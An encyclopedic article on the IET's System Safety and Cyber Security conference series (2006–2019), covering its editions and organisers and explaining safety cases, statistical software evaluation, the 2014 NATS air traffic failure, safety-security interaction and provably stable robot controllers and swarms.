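# The IET System Safety and Cyber Security Conference series

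## The conference series, its organisers and its history

The System Safety and Cyber Security conference (SSCS) was a yearly engineering conference in the United Kingdom. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional society for engineers, opened the series in London in June 2006 as the International Conference on System Safety. It added a cyber security conference in 2012 and put both subjects in the title from 2014. The latest known edition took place in London in October 2019. Speakers came from railways, aviation, defence, nuclear power, the process industries and car manufacturing, and they repeatedly discussed how to show that a system is safe enough to use.

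The IET is a registered charity that runs journals, courses, qualifications and events. In its 2008 *3rd International Conference on System Safety Brochure*, the IET said it had 150,000 members and called itself the largest professional engineering society in Europe.

### The basic terms, with an example

System safety is the engineering discipline of finding the ways a whole system could cause harm and reducing the risk. A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm, such as pressure in a chemical plant's reactor vessel rising above what the wall can bear. Nobody is hurt yet, but the vessel may rupture. In the October 2018 blog post *Changing For The Future Of Safety*, the IET's safety engineers described the aim as reducing or removing the potential for accidents before anyone builds or operates the system. For the reactor, that could mean a thicker wall, a recipe that reacts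 less violently, a control room further away, or operators who have practised what to do when the cooling fails.

It could also mean a trip system, made up of a pressure sensor, a small computer, and a valve that cuts off the feed when the pressure passes a limit. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system like this one working correctly. The valve therefore belongs to both system safety and functional safety, while the thickness of the wall belongs only to system safety.

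IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, according to how reliably they must work. For a trip needed less than once a year, the average probability that it fails when needed must be below 1 in 10 at SIL 1, 1 in 100 at SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 at SIL 3 and 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4.

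Suppose the pressure rises out of control once in ten years, and the owner will accept a rupture no more than once in 2,000 years. The trip may then fail on at most one occasion in 200, because 1/10 × 1/200 = 1/2,000. That falls within SIL 2. Suppose the trip develops a hidden, dangerous fault about once in 100 years, and technicians test it fully every year. A hidden fault lasts half a year on average before a test finds it, so the trip is out of action for about 1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200 of the time, which just meets the target. If technicians tested it every two years, it would be out of action for about 1/100 of the time, which would not meet the target.

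The sum works for parts that break at random. Software faults are present from the first day rather than developing through wear, and they cause failures whenever certain inputs trigger them. IEC 61508 therefore recommends stricter methods of specifying, writing and testing software as the SIL rises. Safety engineers have long disagreed about whether good methods justify a failure figure for the software.

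A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reactor's safety case might start from the claim that the plant is safe to run at this site with this recipe. That claim rests on narrower claims that the engineers have found the hazards, the trip meets SIL 2 and the yearly tests happen. The hazard study, failure records and test logs support those claims. If the owner changes the recipe, someone has to review the argument. In Britain the usual test of "enough" is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a required property, such as safety. Certification is formal acceptance by an authority that the system meets the rules for its use.

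### The editions

The IET moved the conference around Britain for ten years, and from 2016 kept it at Savoy Place, the society's London building. The last column below shows the number of papers in the contents lists of the IET's proceedings for each year from 2006 to 2016, and of the last known printed volume, *12th International Conference on System Safety and Cyber Security Conference* (2017).

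| Year | Place and dates | Name or partner | Printed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | London, 6–8 June | System Safety | 45 |
| 2007 | London, 22–24 October | System Safety | 44 |
| 2008 | Birmingham, 20–22 October | System Safety | 53 |
| 2009 | London, 26–28 October | System Safety, with the annual conference of the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS) | 46 |
| 2010 | Manchester, 18–20 October | System Safety | 40 |
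| 2011 | Birmingham, 20–22 September | System Safety | 31 |
| 2012 | Edinburgh, 15–18 October | System Safety, with the IET's Cyber Security Conference | 36 |
| 2013 | Cardiff, 15–17 October | System Safety, with the IET's Cyber Security Conference | 27 |
| 2014 | Manchester, 15–16 October | System Safety and Cyber Security | 25 |
| 2015 | Bristol, 20–22 October | System Safety and Cyber Security | 27 |
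| 2016 | London, 11–13 October | System Safety and Cyber Security | 16 |
| 2017 | London, 30 October–1 November | System Safety and Cyber Security | 4 |
| 2018 | London, 30–31 October | System Safety and Cyber Security | none known |
| 2019 | London, 21–22 October | System Safety and Cyber Security | none known |

These are the dates the IET announced. The title pages for 2013, 2015 and 2017 leave out the first day.

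The 2008 conference, for example, began with a day of tutorials, including one on complying with IEC 61508 and one on software safety. The next two days had parallel sessions on safety cases, human factors, competence, testing, standards and safety integrity levels, with separate streams for defence, aerospace and rail, as well as a poster session. IET members who booked early paid £395 plus tax for the two days of sessions, and authors paid a reduced rate of £300.

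The IET made several claims about the event's standing without giving attendance figures to support them. In 2008 it called the conference the largest system safety event in Europe, in 2013 "one of the leading safety conferences" in the UK, and by 2015 the largest UK conference for safety and security specialists.

### The organisers

According to the 2008 brochure, the IET's Technical and Professional Networks organised the conference. These are groups of member volunteers, each working on one subject, and the Functional Safety network was the closest to the conference. According to an IET profile from the time of the 2016 conference, Carl Sandom chaired both the network and the conference, ran a safety consultancy called iSys Integrity, and worked mainly in aerospace and defence. He was already conference chair in 2008. The network held its annual open meeting at the 2016 conference.

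By 2017 Chris Johnson, head of computing at the University of Glasgow, had become chairman. The IET's short welcome video, *The 12th International Conference on System Safety and Cyber Security* (2017), came with a summary of his security work, which included protecting chemical, biological and nuclear facilities under a United Nations contract. A recording from the IET (2018) shows him opening the 2018 conference as chairman too. Johnson's name is on 26 of the 394 printed papers, more than anyone else's. Tim Kelly of the University of York has 17 and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center has 15.

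On 30 October 2018, the morning that year's conference opened, the Functional Safety network announced that it was changing its name to System Safety Engineering and making functional safety a subgroup. The committee wrote that good things were happening in pockets, with "no cohesion or direction", and that it wanted the network to cover human factors, large combinations of systems, and the interaction between safety and cyber security.

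### How cyber security came in

The conference had itself turned to security six years earlier, in 2012, when it took in the IET's Cyber Security Conference. The reasoning was roughly that an attacker can disable a protection system just as a stuck valve can. In 2011 no printed paper had "cyber", "security" or a related word in its title. In 2012 ten of 36 did, and in 2014 thirteen of 25 did. The volunteers in the cyber and functional safety networks also drew closer, and Piggin and German (2017) proposed a joint code of practice on behalf of both networks in *IET Safety and Security Code of Practice Brief*.

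Sandom (2013), in *Call For Papers*, presented the merged event to safety engineers as a chance to meet people working in cyber security. The call set no themes. The IET (2013) later listed the papers' topics: safety, cyber security, human factors, process safety, critical infrastructure, risk assessment, testing, trust and embedded systems.

Two years later, Sandom (2015) listed separate topics for safety and security in *Call for Papers*. The safety topics were measurable requirements, hazard identification and independent auditing, and the security topics were persistent attackers, supply chains and emerging standards. He also introduced a theme on automated and autonomous systems. An autonomous system chooses its own actions in some situations. For this theme, he asked for work on certification and regulation, mixing autonomous with conventional systems, and operators' understanding of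 their situation.

That theme is missing from the IET's *Call for speakers for the 12th System Safety and Cyber Security event*, issued for 2017. Its four themes were:

- bringing safety work and cyber security work together
- cyber weaknesses of safety-critical systems, the attacks they invite and the remedies
- how people's behaviour affects both safety and cyber security
- how safety systems and cyber security systems act on one another

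The IET kept the same four headline themes for 2018. It still offered sessions on system and software safety, but all four themes now included cyber security.

### The keynote speakers

Programmes, announcements and recordings confirm the following keynotes. The list is incomplete, since several years have left little trace.

| Year | Speakers and subjects |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Sidney Dekker, human factors; Martyn Thomas, confidence in system safety; Alec Trevett, unmanned aircraft; John Knight, assurance-based development |
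| 2012 | Warren Naylor, the future of system safety; Peter Ladkin, software safety standards; Mike St John-Green, cyber security; Chris Elliott, complex products since the Haddon-Cave review of a 2006 RAF crash |
| 2013 | Les Hatton, where safety stops and security starts; Ian Bryant, "Who Wants Stovepipes?"; Tony Cant, the future of system safety; Rich Jones, civil aviation |
| 2014 | Julian Young, whether cyber security is hard or common sense; Colin Williams, robots and sentience; Matthew Squair, the limits of foresight |
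| 2015 | Chris Hankin, subject not recorded; Malcolm Cook |
| 2016 | Martyn Thomas, national cyber security; Philippa Gardner, verified software |

The table does not include Erik Hollnagel or James Reason, two of the best-known accident researchers. Hollnagel's paper on resilience engineering is the last in the 2006 volume. Reason's "The Human Contribution to System Safety" appears near the end of the 2009 volume and is about thirty pages long, while most papers there are about six. Both look like invited talks, but neither volume's contents list marks them as keynotes.

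Hollnagel's subject, resilience engineering, was new to many engineers at the time. Baxter's *Resilience Engineering* explains that it is about systems that keep working under adverse conditions, foreseen or not, often because people make them work. Reason had long argued for looking past the person who made the last mistake. *Personal Qualities Make the ‘System’ Work* (2009), AeroSafety World's review of his book *The Human Contribution*, summarises his "Swiss cheese" model, in which latent weaknesses in an organisation occasionally line up with somebody's error and an accident can briefly get through all the defences.

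Hankin, of Imperial College London, spoke on the opening morning in Bristol. The IET's recording is titled only *Keynote Address* (2015), and its keywords include "industrial", "control" and "cyber security".

Thomas is the only speaker known to have given keynotes under both names of the conference. In 2008 he spoke about how much confidence anyone can have in a system's safety. In 2016 he gave the opening address, which the IET summarised in advance, on defending the country. He criticised two beliefs behind the strategy of the time. The first was that developers can show a system to be secure by testing it and fixing the faults they find, when even months of testing leave the vast majority of a program's states untried. The second was that training will make people behave securely when doing so is inconvenient, when in his view people will open any email attachment they receive. He wanted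 assurance based on scientific principles as strong as those behind other engineering products. Gardner, also of Imperial, spoke at the same conference on verified software, meaning programs mathematically proven to meet their specifications. Her talk was part of a panel on the National Cyber Security Strategy, according to Imperial College London's *Keynote talk at the IET SSCS Conference* (2016).

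The 2018 conference again opened with security, and its keynotes dealt with attacks by foreign states on national infrastructure, according to the IET's note with its recording.

### From papers to talks

The printed proceedings began shrinking long before they stopped appearing. The first four volumes average 47 papers, and those from 2012 to 2015 average 29. Adding cyber security can hardly have started the decline, since the count had already fallen from 53 to 31 by 2011 and rose slightly in the year of the merger.

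The conference continued to publish papers after filming began, at least at first, and most of the recordings from 2012 and 2013 show authors presenting their papers. The IET's *2012 safety conference videos* cover four keynotes and 16 other talks, all of which are in the printed volume. Its *2013 safety conference videos* cover four keynotes, eight talks that also exist as papers, and three contributions to a round table on transport.

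The IET stopped asking for full papers in its 2017 call. In 2013, authors submitted a two-page abstract by 3 May, heard from the reviewers in June, sent a full paper by 26 July and received a second decision in August. The IET then published the accepted papers and submitted them to the main engineering indexes. It still offered peer review in 2015, and Sandom (2016), in *SSCS 2016 Call for Papers*, still asked for papers, though he had to extend the deadline. The 2017 call was for speakers. It asked for proposals of up to 500 words for presentations and workshops, to be sent to an event producer, and did not mention full papers or peer review. It also promised decisions by 30 April on abstracts due by 15 May, which was presumably a mistake. Four papers were still published that year.

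The event had changed by 2019. SaRS's *SSCS 2019*, an advertisement to the society's members, lists ten speakers by job title, only one of whom held a university post. The others include the head of cyber security at the energy regulator Ofgem, a deputy technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, an investigator from the healthcare safety body HSIB, and people from IBM, BAE Systems, Atkins and the Malaysian oil company Petronas. Another worked at Yorkshire Water in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical processes such as pumping and treatment. The chief attraction in 2013 had been publication, but the 2019 event was advertised as a way to gain "competitive advantage" and become a thought leader in a field that draws heavy investment. Taken with the paper counts and the new form of call, this is good evidence that the series moved from papers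 to talks, and that the decisive change came between the 2016 and 2017 editions. The move makes the series considerably harder to study afterwards, because a talk without a paper leaves at most an abstract.

### After 2019

No later edition is known, nor any announcement that the IET closed the series. The network behind it continued to run webinars, including some on AI in 2020 and 2021. The IET's *Navigating the Challenges of Functional Safety Management* (2024) is a recording of a webinar on competence, and the IET's *System safety engineering* page has others on connected devices, on safety and cyber security together, and on the special requirements of AI. The IET also runs a Cyber Security for Critical Industries Conference, with editions in October 2025 and September 2026. Its subject overlaps with that of the later SSCS conferences, but calling it their successor would be a guess.

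Engineers in Britain can also publish on system safety at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, a three-day event held every February by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2024), a professional network of engineers, academics, tool suppliers and regulators. The symposium is older than the IET's series. *Achieving Systems Safety*, edited by Dale and Anderson (2012), contains the papers of the twentieth annual meeting, which puts the first in 1993. The two events shared contributors. Johnson's (2015) symposium paper, *Why We Cannot (Yet) Ensure the Cyber-Security of Safety-Critical Systems*, would also have suited SSCS. It describes how off-the-shelf software such as Linux has spread through aviation, shipping, rail and power generation, bringing weaknesses that many more people know how to exploit. The February 2019 symposium, held eight months before the last known SSCS, included a session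 on autonomy and AI.

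## How papers argued that software is safe and secure enough

Engineers long protected industrial plants against broken parts by adding spares. In a 2017 lecture at Gresham College, Martyn Thomas said that pipes corroded and valves stuck in the older kind of plant, so designers tried to ensure that no single broken component could cause an accident. A spare valve helps because two valves seldom stick on the same day, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first and fails on the same input.

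Testing finds some of those mistakes. But a routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing a million a second would take more than 580,000 years. Engineers therefore have to explain why the untested inputs are safe, or at least why a dangerous one will occur rarely enough.

### Matching evidence to claims

At the 2009 conference, Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly of the University of York addressed how much evidence is enough to show that software is safe. Guidance at the time listed types of evidence a developer might offer, such as test results and code reviews. Their follow-up paper, *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, argued that such a list cannot settle whether the evidence is sufficient. In their view, the only way to tell is to ask how well each item supports a specific, explicit claim in the safety argument.

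In the reactor trip example from the previous section, the hazard is pressure above the limit. The software contributes to it if it closes the feed valve too late or not at all. Engineers turn that into a requirement, for example that the program must order the valve shut within 200 milliseconds of a reading above 12 bar. They then claim that the program meets this requirement for every possible reading.

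Tests with readings just below and just above 12 bar support the claim for those readings. They are weak evidence about the slowest possible response, because they may not have run the slowest path through the code. An analysis of the worst-case running time provides that evidence. Neither the tests nor the analysis shows whether 12 bar is the right limit, which depends on the chemistry and the strength of the vessel.

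To decide whether the evidence is enough, the engineers write down their remaining doubts, which the York researchers call assurance deficits. Suppose the team ran its timing tests on a simulator instead of the trip's own processor. Repeating them on the real processor takes a day, and an error could lead to a rupture, so the team should repeat them. A mathematical proof of the program that draws the operator's pressure graph might take months and have no effect on the valve, so the team can reasonably leave it out. This reasoning is similar to the ALARP test, but applied to doubt instead of risk.

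Large projects have a further difficulty, because the company that writes the software often does not know the hazards of the aircraft or ship that will carry it, and the buyer cannot see how the software works. Hawkins and Kelly (2012), in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, set out for defence projects what a supplier should hand over. Their framework has five principles, which apply to all software that may contribute to a hazard. In the form in which the York group later published them, the principles are roughly these:

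- The safety requirements cover everything the software could contribute to the system's hazards.
- The requirements keep their meaning as designers break them down into smaller ones.
- The finished software meets them.
- The developers find and deal with any hazardous behaviour that their own design has introduced.
- The confidence in all of this is in proportion to the risk.

The method still depends on judgement. Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether the same timing analysis is enough, and the argument will not cover a hazard that everyone overlooked. But the method lets reviewers say exactly which claim they doubt, which is harder when a developer presents only test reports and a certificate of compliance.

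### Counting demands without a failure

Some buyers would prefer a numerical estimate of how safe the software is. If a program has already run for years elsewhere without failing, that record seems like reasonable evidence, and an annex to IEC 61508 describes how to use it.

The mathematics is short. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the demands made on it, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)^n. To show with confidence C that the true failure probability is below p, an engineer needs enough demands to make that chance no larger than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives:

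n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0001 and C = 99%, n is about 46,050. For small p, n is about 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 3/p at 95%. The reactor trip, which is allowed to fail on one demand in 200, needs 919 demands without a failure at 99% confidence. With one real demand every ten years, a single plant would take 9,190 years to reach that number, so the owner would have to pool records from many plants or simulate the demands.

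Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calculated how long a failure-free record must be to match the limit for each SIL. The table gives the figures for 99% confidence, with hours also converted into years. The hours apply to functions that work continuously. IEC 61508 sets its numerical limits for whole safety functions, which always include some hardware, and gives no explicit figure for software alone.

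| Level | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | The same in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 46 | 460,000 | 52 |
| SIL 2 | 460 | 4.6 million | 525 |
| SIL 3 | 4,600 | 46 million | 5,250 |
| SIL 4 | 46,000 | 460 million | 52,500 |

A thousand identical units could accumulate the hours needed for SIL 3 in a little over five years. But a single failure in the record raises the number of demands needed from 46,050 to about 66,400, and if the developers then correct the fault, they have a new program with no record.

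Ladkin describes 99% confidence as a better than 99-in-100 chance that the software meets the target. Strictly, it means that a program that just missed the target would pass the test at most once in a hundred tries. The two readings give nearly the same result if the engineer initially considers every failure probability equally likely, but an engineer with good reason to distrust the developer should be less than 99% confident that the software meets the target.

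Most of Ladkin's paper is about the conditions behind the formula. He started from a query he received from industry in 2010 and concluded that the annex was not a helpful guide.

The first condition is that future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin gives the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never appears in the supplier's records but occasionally occurs in the customer's plant, where it puts the program into maintenance mode and stops it from doing its job. The prediction is therefore wrong, even though the two sets of inputs otherwise match.

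Software can also depend on something outside the recorded inputs. In another of his cases, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A long record gathered in places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

The formula also requires that somebody noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another failure hid, and that one demand does not affect the next. Some nuclear protection systems nearly meet the last condition, since they start from a fixed state, respond to a few readings over a short period and then reset. The condition is much harder to meet with an operating system. Ladkin imagines a customer who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours logged,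 more than twice what the table requires.

Ladkin's first argument against this customer is weak. He points out that a system a few microseconds from an inevitable failure is certain to fail, while one that has just started is not, so the chance of failure varies over time. But anyone who picks the moment just before a radioactive atom decays, knowing that it will, can say the same of the atom, even though radioactive decay is the textbook case of a constant chance. He concedes in a footnote that people can probably get round the example.

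Ladkin's second argument is better. It treats each run, from start-up to shut-down, as one trial. The input to a trial is then everything the system received during the run, including the timing, and probably no such sequence has ever occurred twice. Ladkin says that exactly the same sequences would have to occur again in future use. That is too strict, because two samples can come from the same distribution without sharing a member. But the customer has examples of so few of the possible sequences that there is no practical way to show that the distributions match. Ladkin calls the exercise close to infeasible, yet the annex recommends the approach as "particularly appropriate" for operating systems.

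Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote a longer guide, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, as part of a project to replace the annex. In 2022 two other engineers, Daniels and Tudor, called the whole statistical model flawed. Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples broke the conditions for using it. The reply defends the mathematics well enough, but it also confirms that the method has a narrow use. It suits a simple protection function that resets after each demand, and is of little use to someone buying a large general-purpose program.

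### Probative blindness

Both approaches assume that people who collect safety evidence would act on bad news. Rae, McDermid, Alexander and Nicholson questioned this at the 2014 conference, in a paper on what they called probative blindness. McDermid also gave a keynote on it, which showed how safety activity can fail to update beliefs about safety, according to the IET's page for the talk (McDermid, 2014, *Probative blindness*). Bishop (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, said the talk was about people who ignore contrary evidence or do not look for it.

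Suppose a manager is 90% sure that a design is safe and orders a review. If the reviewers would approve any design, their approval should leave the manager's confidence at 90%. If they would approve every safe design but only one unsafe design in ten, their approval should raise it to about 99%. The two reviews may cost the same and produce reports of the same length, so a manager could pay for the first and come away with confidence that only the second would justify.

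Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review of the 2006 crash of an RAF Nimrod, recalled in a speech that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–5. The contractors produced a large amount of paper concluding that the Nimrod was safe, but missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety". The aircraft was lost after refuelling in the air, with all 14 people on board.

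Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, developed the idea from historical cases and said that it also appears in everyday safety work. Cases chosen after an accident can show that the problem exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because nobody investigates empty reviews of designs that happened to be safe. Organisers can still apply the idea by writing down, before a review begins, which result would make them change the design or delay its use. If they cannot think of one, the money would probably be better spent elsewhere.

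In *How did systems get so safe without adequate analysis methods?*, McDermid and Rae (2014) noted that fatal accident rates had been falling for decades across many industries, even though engineers were still using analysis methods designed decades earlier for much simpler systems, and often using them badly. They extended this criticism to safety standards. They asked how systems had become so safe so that effort could be directed towards whatever had worked.

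A company cannot use its low accident rate to prove that its hazard analysis works, because the low rate may be due to generous design margins, lessons from earlier crashes, or operators who cope when equipment fails. For the same reason, a critic who finds a bad safety case has not shown that the system is dangerous.

### The air traffic failure of 12 December 2014

Two months after that conference, a computer failure restricted flights over much of England and Wales. McDermid joined the panel that investigated it, and Peter Whysall of the air traffic company NATS was the panel's secretary. The two brought an analysis of the failure to the 2015 conference in Bristol. The details here come from the panel's report, *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

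At the control centre in Swanwick, a computer called the System Flight Server supplied data to the controllers' workstations. It kept a table of the controller and supervisor roles in use. The correct limit was 193 civil and military roles combined, but one module checked the table against the civil limit of 151. The mistake dated from the 1990s and had done no harm since the centre opened in 2002, because the number of roles had never gone above 151.

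On 11 December NATS added some military roles, which brought the total to 153. That alone did not cause a failure, because the faulty check ran only when a workstation entered Watching Mode, which was left over from training and which controllers did not need. At 14:44 the next day, somebody accidentally selected Watching Mode by pressing a button on a workstation that was not signed on. The server built a table with 153 entries, compared that number with 151 and reported an internal error.

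The designers had programmed the server to shut down after such an error, since wrong data on a controller's screen could be dangerous. A second server took over and repeated the last commands, as it should after a hardware fault. But it ran the same software, so it hit the same mistake and shut down too.

NATS stopped departures from London's airports, and controllers switched to manual methods. Engineers had one server working again after about an hour. NATS counted 353 delayed flights and about 150 cancellations, and estimated that the disruption and its knock-on effects affected up to 230,000 passengers that day. The panel found no sign that any aircraft had come closer to another than the rules allow.

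Several checks could have caught the fault. The developers had formally inspected the module and corrected other faults they found. The module passed all its tests. The acceptance tests used more than 130 roles but fewer than 151, and the NATS laboratory normally ran with 146, which resembled real operations at the time. After a similar fault in the same package had also brought down both servers, engineers fixed it in 1996 but did not review the rest of the package.

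The panel did not think that more testing of the whole system was the solution. It estimated that trying every combination of workstation modes, at one second each, would take about 100 years. Inspecting individual modules was more promising because the mistake was visible in the text. The module's specification referred to "any" role, but the code used data that had room only for civil roles.

The case supports Ladkin's warning about inputs. The change of 11 December put the system in conditions that its twelve years of operation had not covered, so those years gave no evidence about how it would behave with 153 roles. The case also shows that a spare computer does little to protect against a design fault. Two servers that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if they share the fault that causes them.

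The NATS software assurance argument was more than paper safety. The panel rated it very highly by the standards of the industry, and noted that it included a search for evidence against its own claims. About two faults were found per 10,000 lines of recently written or changed code, a rate comparable with good safety-critical software. The whole system had more than two million lines, which at the same rate would mean some 400 faults.

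NATS did miss a warning in daily operations. Controllers had been selecting Watching Mode by accident several times a week, despite an instruction not to use it. The panel thought a system for reporting minor errors might have brought this to someone's attention, and recommended that NATS consider one. It also recommended having complete development records for the software in use, because those for the faulty module had to come from the United States, and considering whether modern tools for analysing code would be worth their cost. It wanted NATS to keep its detailed logs and its developers' live access to them, which had let engineers find one wrong limit in two million lines of code within hours. NATS corrected the limit in days, whereas removing Watching Mode would have taken months and might have created new faults.

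The Civil Aviation Authority followed up these recommendations in *Implementation of the recommendations from the independent enquiry* (2016). In August 2023 a different NATS system, which processes flight plans, stopped after what engineers called a critical exception. Its backup received the same flight plan and also stopped. Airport Technology reported more than 1,500 cancelled flights, and Airlines UK's *UK airlines response to Independent report into August 2023 NATS IT failure* (2024) put the number of affected customers at almost a million. The 2023 failure had a different cause in the code, but it again showed that a backup running the same software offers no protection from an input the software cannot handle.

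### What an attacker changes

Nobody at Swanwick meant to trigger the fault, but someone who knew about it and had access to a workstation could have done so deliberately by pressing the button repeatedly on a busy afternoon.

The possibility of an attack undermines the statistics. If only one input in a billion triggers a fault, a run of 46,050 random demands has about one chance in 22,000 of revealing it, and the fault hardly matters in ordinary use. But an attacker who learns of the input can send it every time. Ladkin noted in a footnote about the hidden maintenance mode that a malicious insider who knew the right combination could keep the software out of action almost continually.

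Attacks also undermine calculations that multiply one small probability by another. The estimate of one reactor rupture in 2,000 years relied on the assumption that whatever raises the pressure does not also disable the trip. Someone who breaks into a network shared by the control computer and the trip can raise the pressure and disable the trip at the same time. If that happened once in 500 years, the plant would have a rupture about once in 400 years, five times the rate its owner had accepted. No one can measure how often such an attack would happen, because that depends on who wants to attack the plant and how skilled they are.

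In workshop slides, Bloomfield (2019) defined safety by the damage a system can do to its environment, and security by the damage the environment can do to the system. He gave the slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe", and cited a 2014 attack on a German steel mill that began with deceptive emails. The definitions help explain why safety and security specialists had long worked separately, and why a plant's safety case needs both.

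Safety and security teams also conflict over patches. A security team that learns of a weakness wants to install the patch within days. The safety team sees the patch as a change to the program, so strictly speaking the record of failure-free demands restarts from zero, and every claim that relied on the old code must be reviewed. Leaving the weakness in place is no safer, because the old evidence never covered an attacker who knew about it. One way to reduce the conflict is to keep the safety function small and separate, so that most patches don't affect it. Engineers then have to show that the function really is separate, and given the GPS example, they should be slow to accept a developer's assurance that it is.

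At the 2015 conference, St John-Green, Piggin, McDermid and Oates presented a paper on combining safety and security risk assessment. Kriaa and colleagues presented S-CUBE, a method for modelling both in industrial control systems. An engineer builds a model of the control system from a library of typical components, which includes the ways each can break down or be attacked. Software then works out which sequences of breakdowns and attacks lead to an accident. For the reactor, one sequence might combine a stolen password with a valve that had already stuck, which a safety analyst and a security analyst working separately could both miss. The method can also estimate how likely each sequence is, but the estimates depend on the same unmeasurable attack rates.

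In 2017, Piggin and German proposed a joint code on cyber security and safety. The IET has since published a *Code of Practice* on the subject for engineers and managers responsible for keeping a system safe when somebody may be trying to attack it.

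## Control systems that learn or adapt

The reactor trip in the earlier examples runs the same program from one yearly test to the next. Engineers specify in advance what it must do, collect evidence that it does so, and get it approved. If a program changes its own rules while it works, that evidence applies only to an earlier version. The count of failure-free demands restarts after each change, as it does after a patch, so the count never exceeds one for a trip that adjusts itself after every demand.

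In *Autonomous Systems and Safety*, a blog post from January 2017, Alan Winfield wrote that aircraft autopilots do not learn because approval assumes that the system will never change, so any learning afterwards makes the approval invalid. A reader objected that developers can train a system before release, freeze it, test the frozen version, and save data from the field for the next release. Winfield agreed that this deals with the learning. He still worried about neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, because nobody can look inside a trained one and see why it makes a particular decision.

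That claim is too strong today, since researchers can trace some of what happens inside these networks. But they still cannot read a network as an inspector reads code. A badly trained network has no single faulty line to find, unlike the Swanwick software, where the wrong limit was visible in the text of one module.

However, a frozen program cannot respond when the machine it controls wears out or breaks in a new way. Several papers in the IET series therefore looked for a property that would stay true however the system behaved or changed.

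### Proving that a controller stays within bounds

In *Designing intelligent control systems for safety critical applications*, presented at the first conference, Harper and Winfield (2006) proposed a way to design behaviour-based controllers, which combine simple reactions, such as "turn away from walls" and "head for the light", without a central plan. They wanted to prove safety using Lyapunov stability theory, which shows whether a moving system stays near a chosen state.

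A small example of the idea (not theirs) is a robot following a path with a drop one metre to the side. Let x be its distance from the centre of the path, and suppose it steers back at a speed proportional to its error:

dx/dt = −kx

The function V = x² is zero at the centre and grows with distance. Its rate of change is 2x × (−kx) = −2kx², which is never positive if k is positive. V therefore never increases, so a robot that starts within half a metre of the centre stays within that distance and never reaches the drop. The proof covers every starting point in that strip without testing any of them. It also holds for every positive k, so the robot could adjust k as it learned and still be safe.

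In the 2006 journal paper *A methodology for provably stable behaviour-based intelligent control*, Harper and Winfield extended the standard theory to controllers in which one behaviour can override another. They expressed both safety and liveness (the property that the system eventually does its job) in terms of stability. They also argued that simple, non-symbolic computing mechanisms would make failures easier to analyse.

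A proof of this kind applies to equations that may not describe the real machine accurately. Suppose the robot's computer corrects its course only once a second, with k = 3 per second. An error of 10 cm becomes 20 cm on the other side, then 40 cm, 80 cm and 160 cm, and the robot goes over the edge even though k is positive. The proof also does not help if a faulty sensor misplaces the centre of the path. Engineers still have to show that the equations match the robot closely enough, and that any learning keeps k in the range where they do.

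### Robot swarms

Also in 2006, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini asked in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* whether groups of simple robots could do safety-critical work. The robots follow local rules without a leader, and the useful behaviour appears only when many of them interact. The swarm does not learn, but making a safety case for it is similarly difficult because no line of code specifies what the whole swarm will do.

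The case study simulates 30 robots that surround an object, which could stand for a toxic hazard. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbours over a short-range radio. When it loses contact with a neighbour, it counts how many of its other neighbours are still in contact with the missing robot. If the count is at or below a threshold, usually two or three, the robot turns round because it may be leaving the swarm. A robot that senses the object sets its threshold to infinity, so it turns back after any lost contact. This difference in movement draws the whole swarm towards the object and eventually around it.

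The researchers then listed six faults a robot could have and worked out how each would affect five behaviours of the swarm. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. A completely dead robot did little harm, because the others treated it as an obstacle and went round it. The worst case was a robot with a dead motor and a working radio. The others still counted this robot as a member and stayed near it, which anchored the swarm and could keep it from reaching the object.

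The count slightly overstates how robust the swarm is, because all six serious combinations affect moving to the object, avoiding obstacles or containing the object, the behaviours the job depends on most.

They also tried to calculate the swarm's reliability. Let p₁ be the chance that a robot's motor fails while its radio works, p₆ the chance that it fails completely, and N the number of robots. They suggested:

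R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N

The first term is the chance that no robot anchors the swarm, and the second is the chance that every robot is dead. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the best swarm size is between three and four robots. Three robots give a reliability of 99.6%, but 30 give only 97.0%, because each extra robot could also anchor the swarm.

Winfield and colleagues reasonably used this result to argue for reducing motor failures. But the formula treats any anchored robot as a failure of the whole swarm and assumes a single working robot can finish the task, which they had already said was untrue. If the task needed three working robots, all the robots in a swarm of three would be working only about 73% of the time. The formula also leaves out failures of a robot's control system, although their own analysis found that these could anchor the swarm too. They recommended a better model based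 on the smallest number of robots that can do the task.

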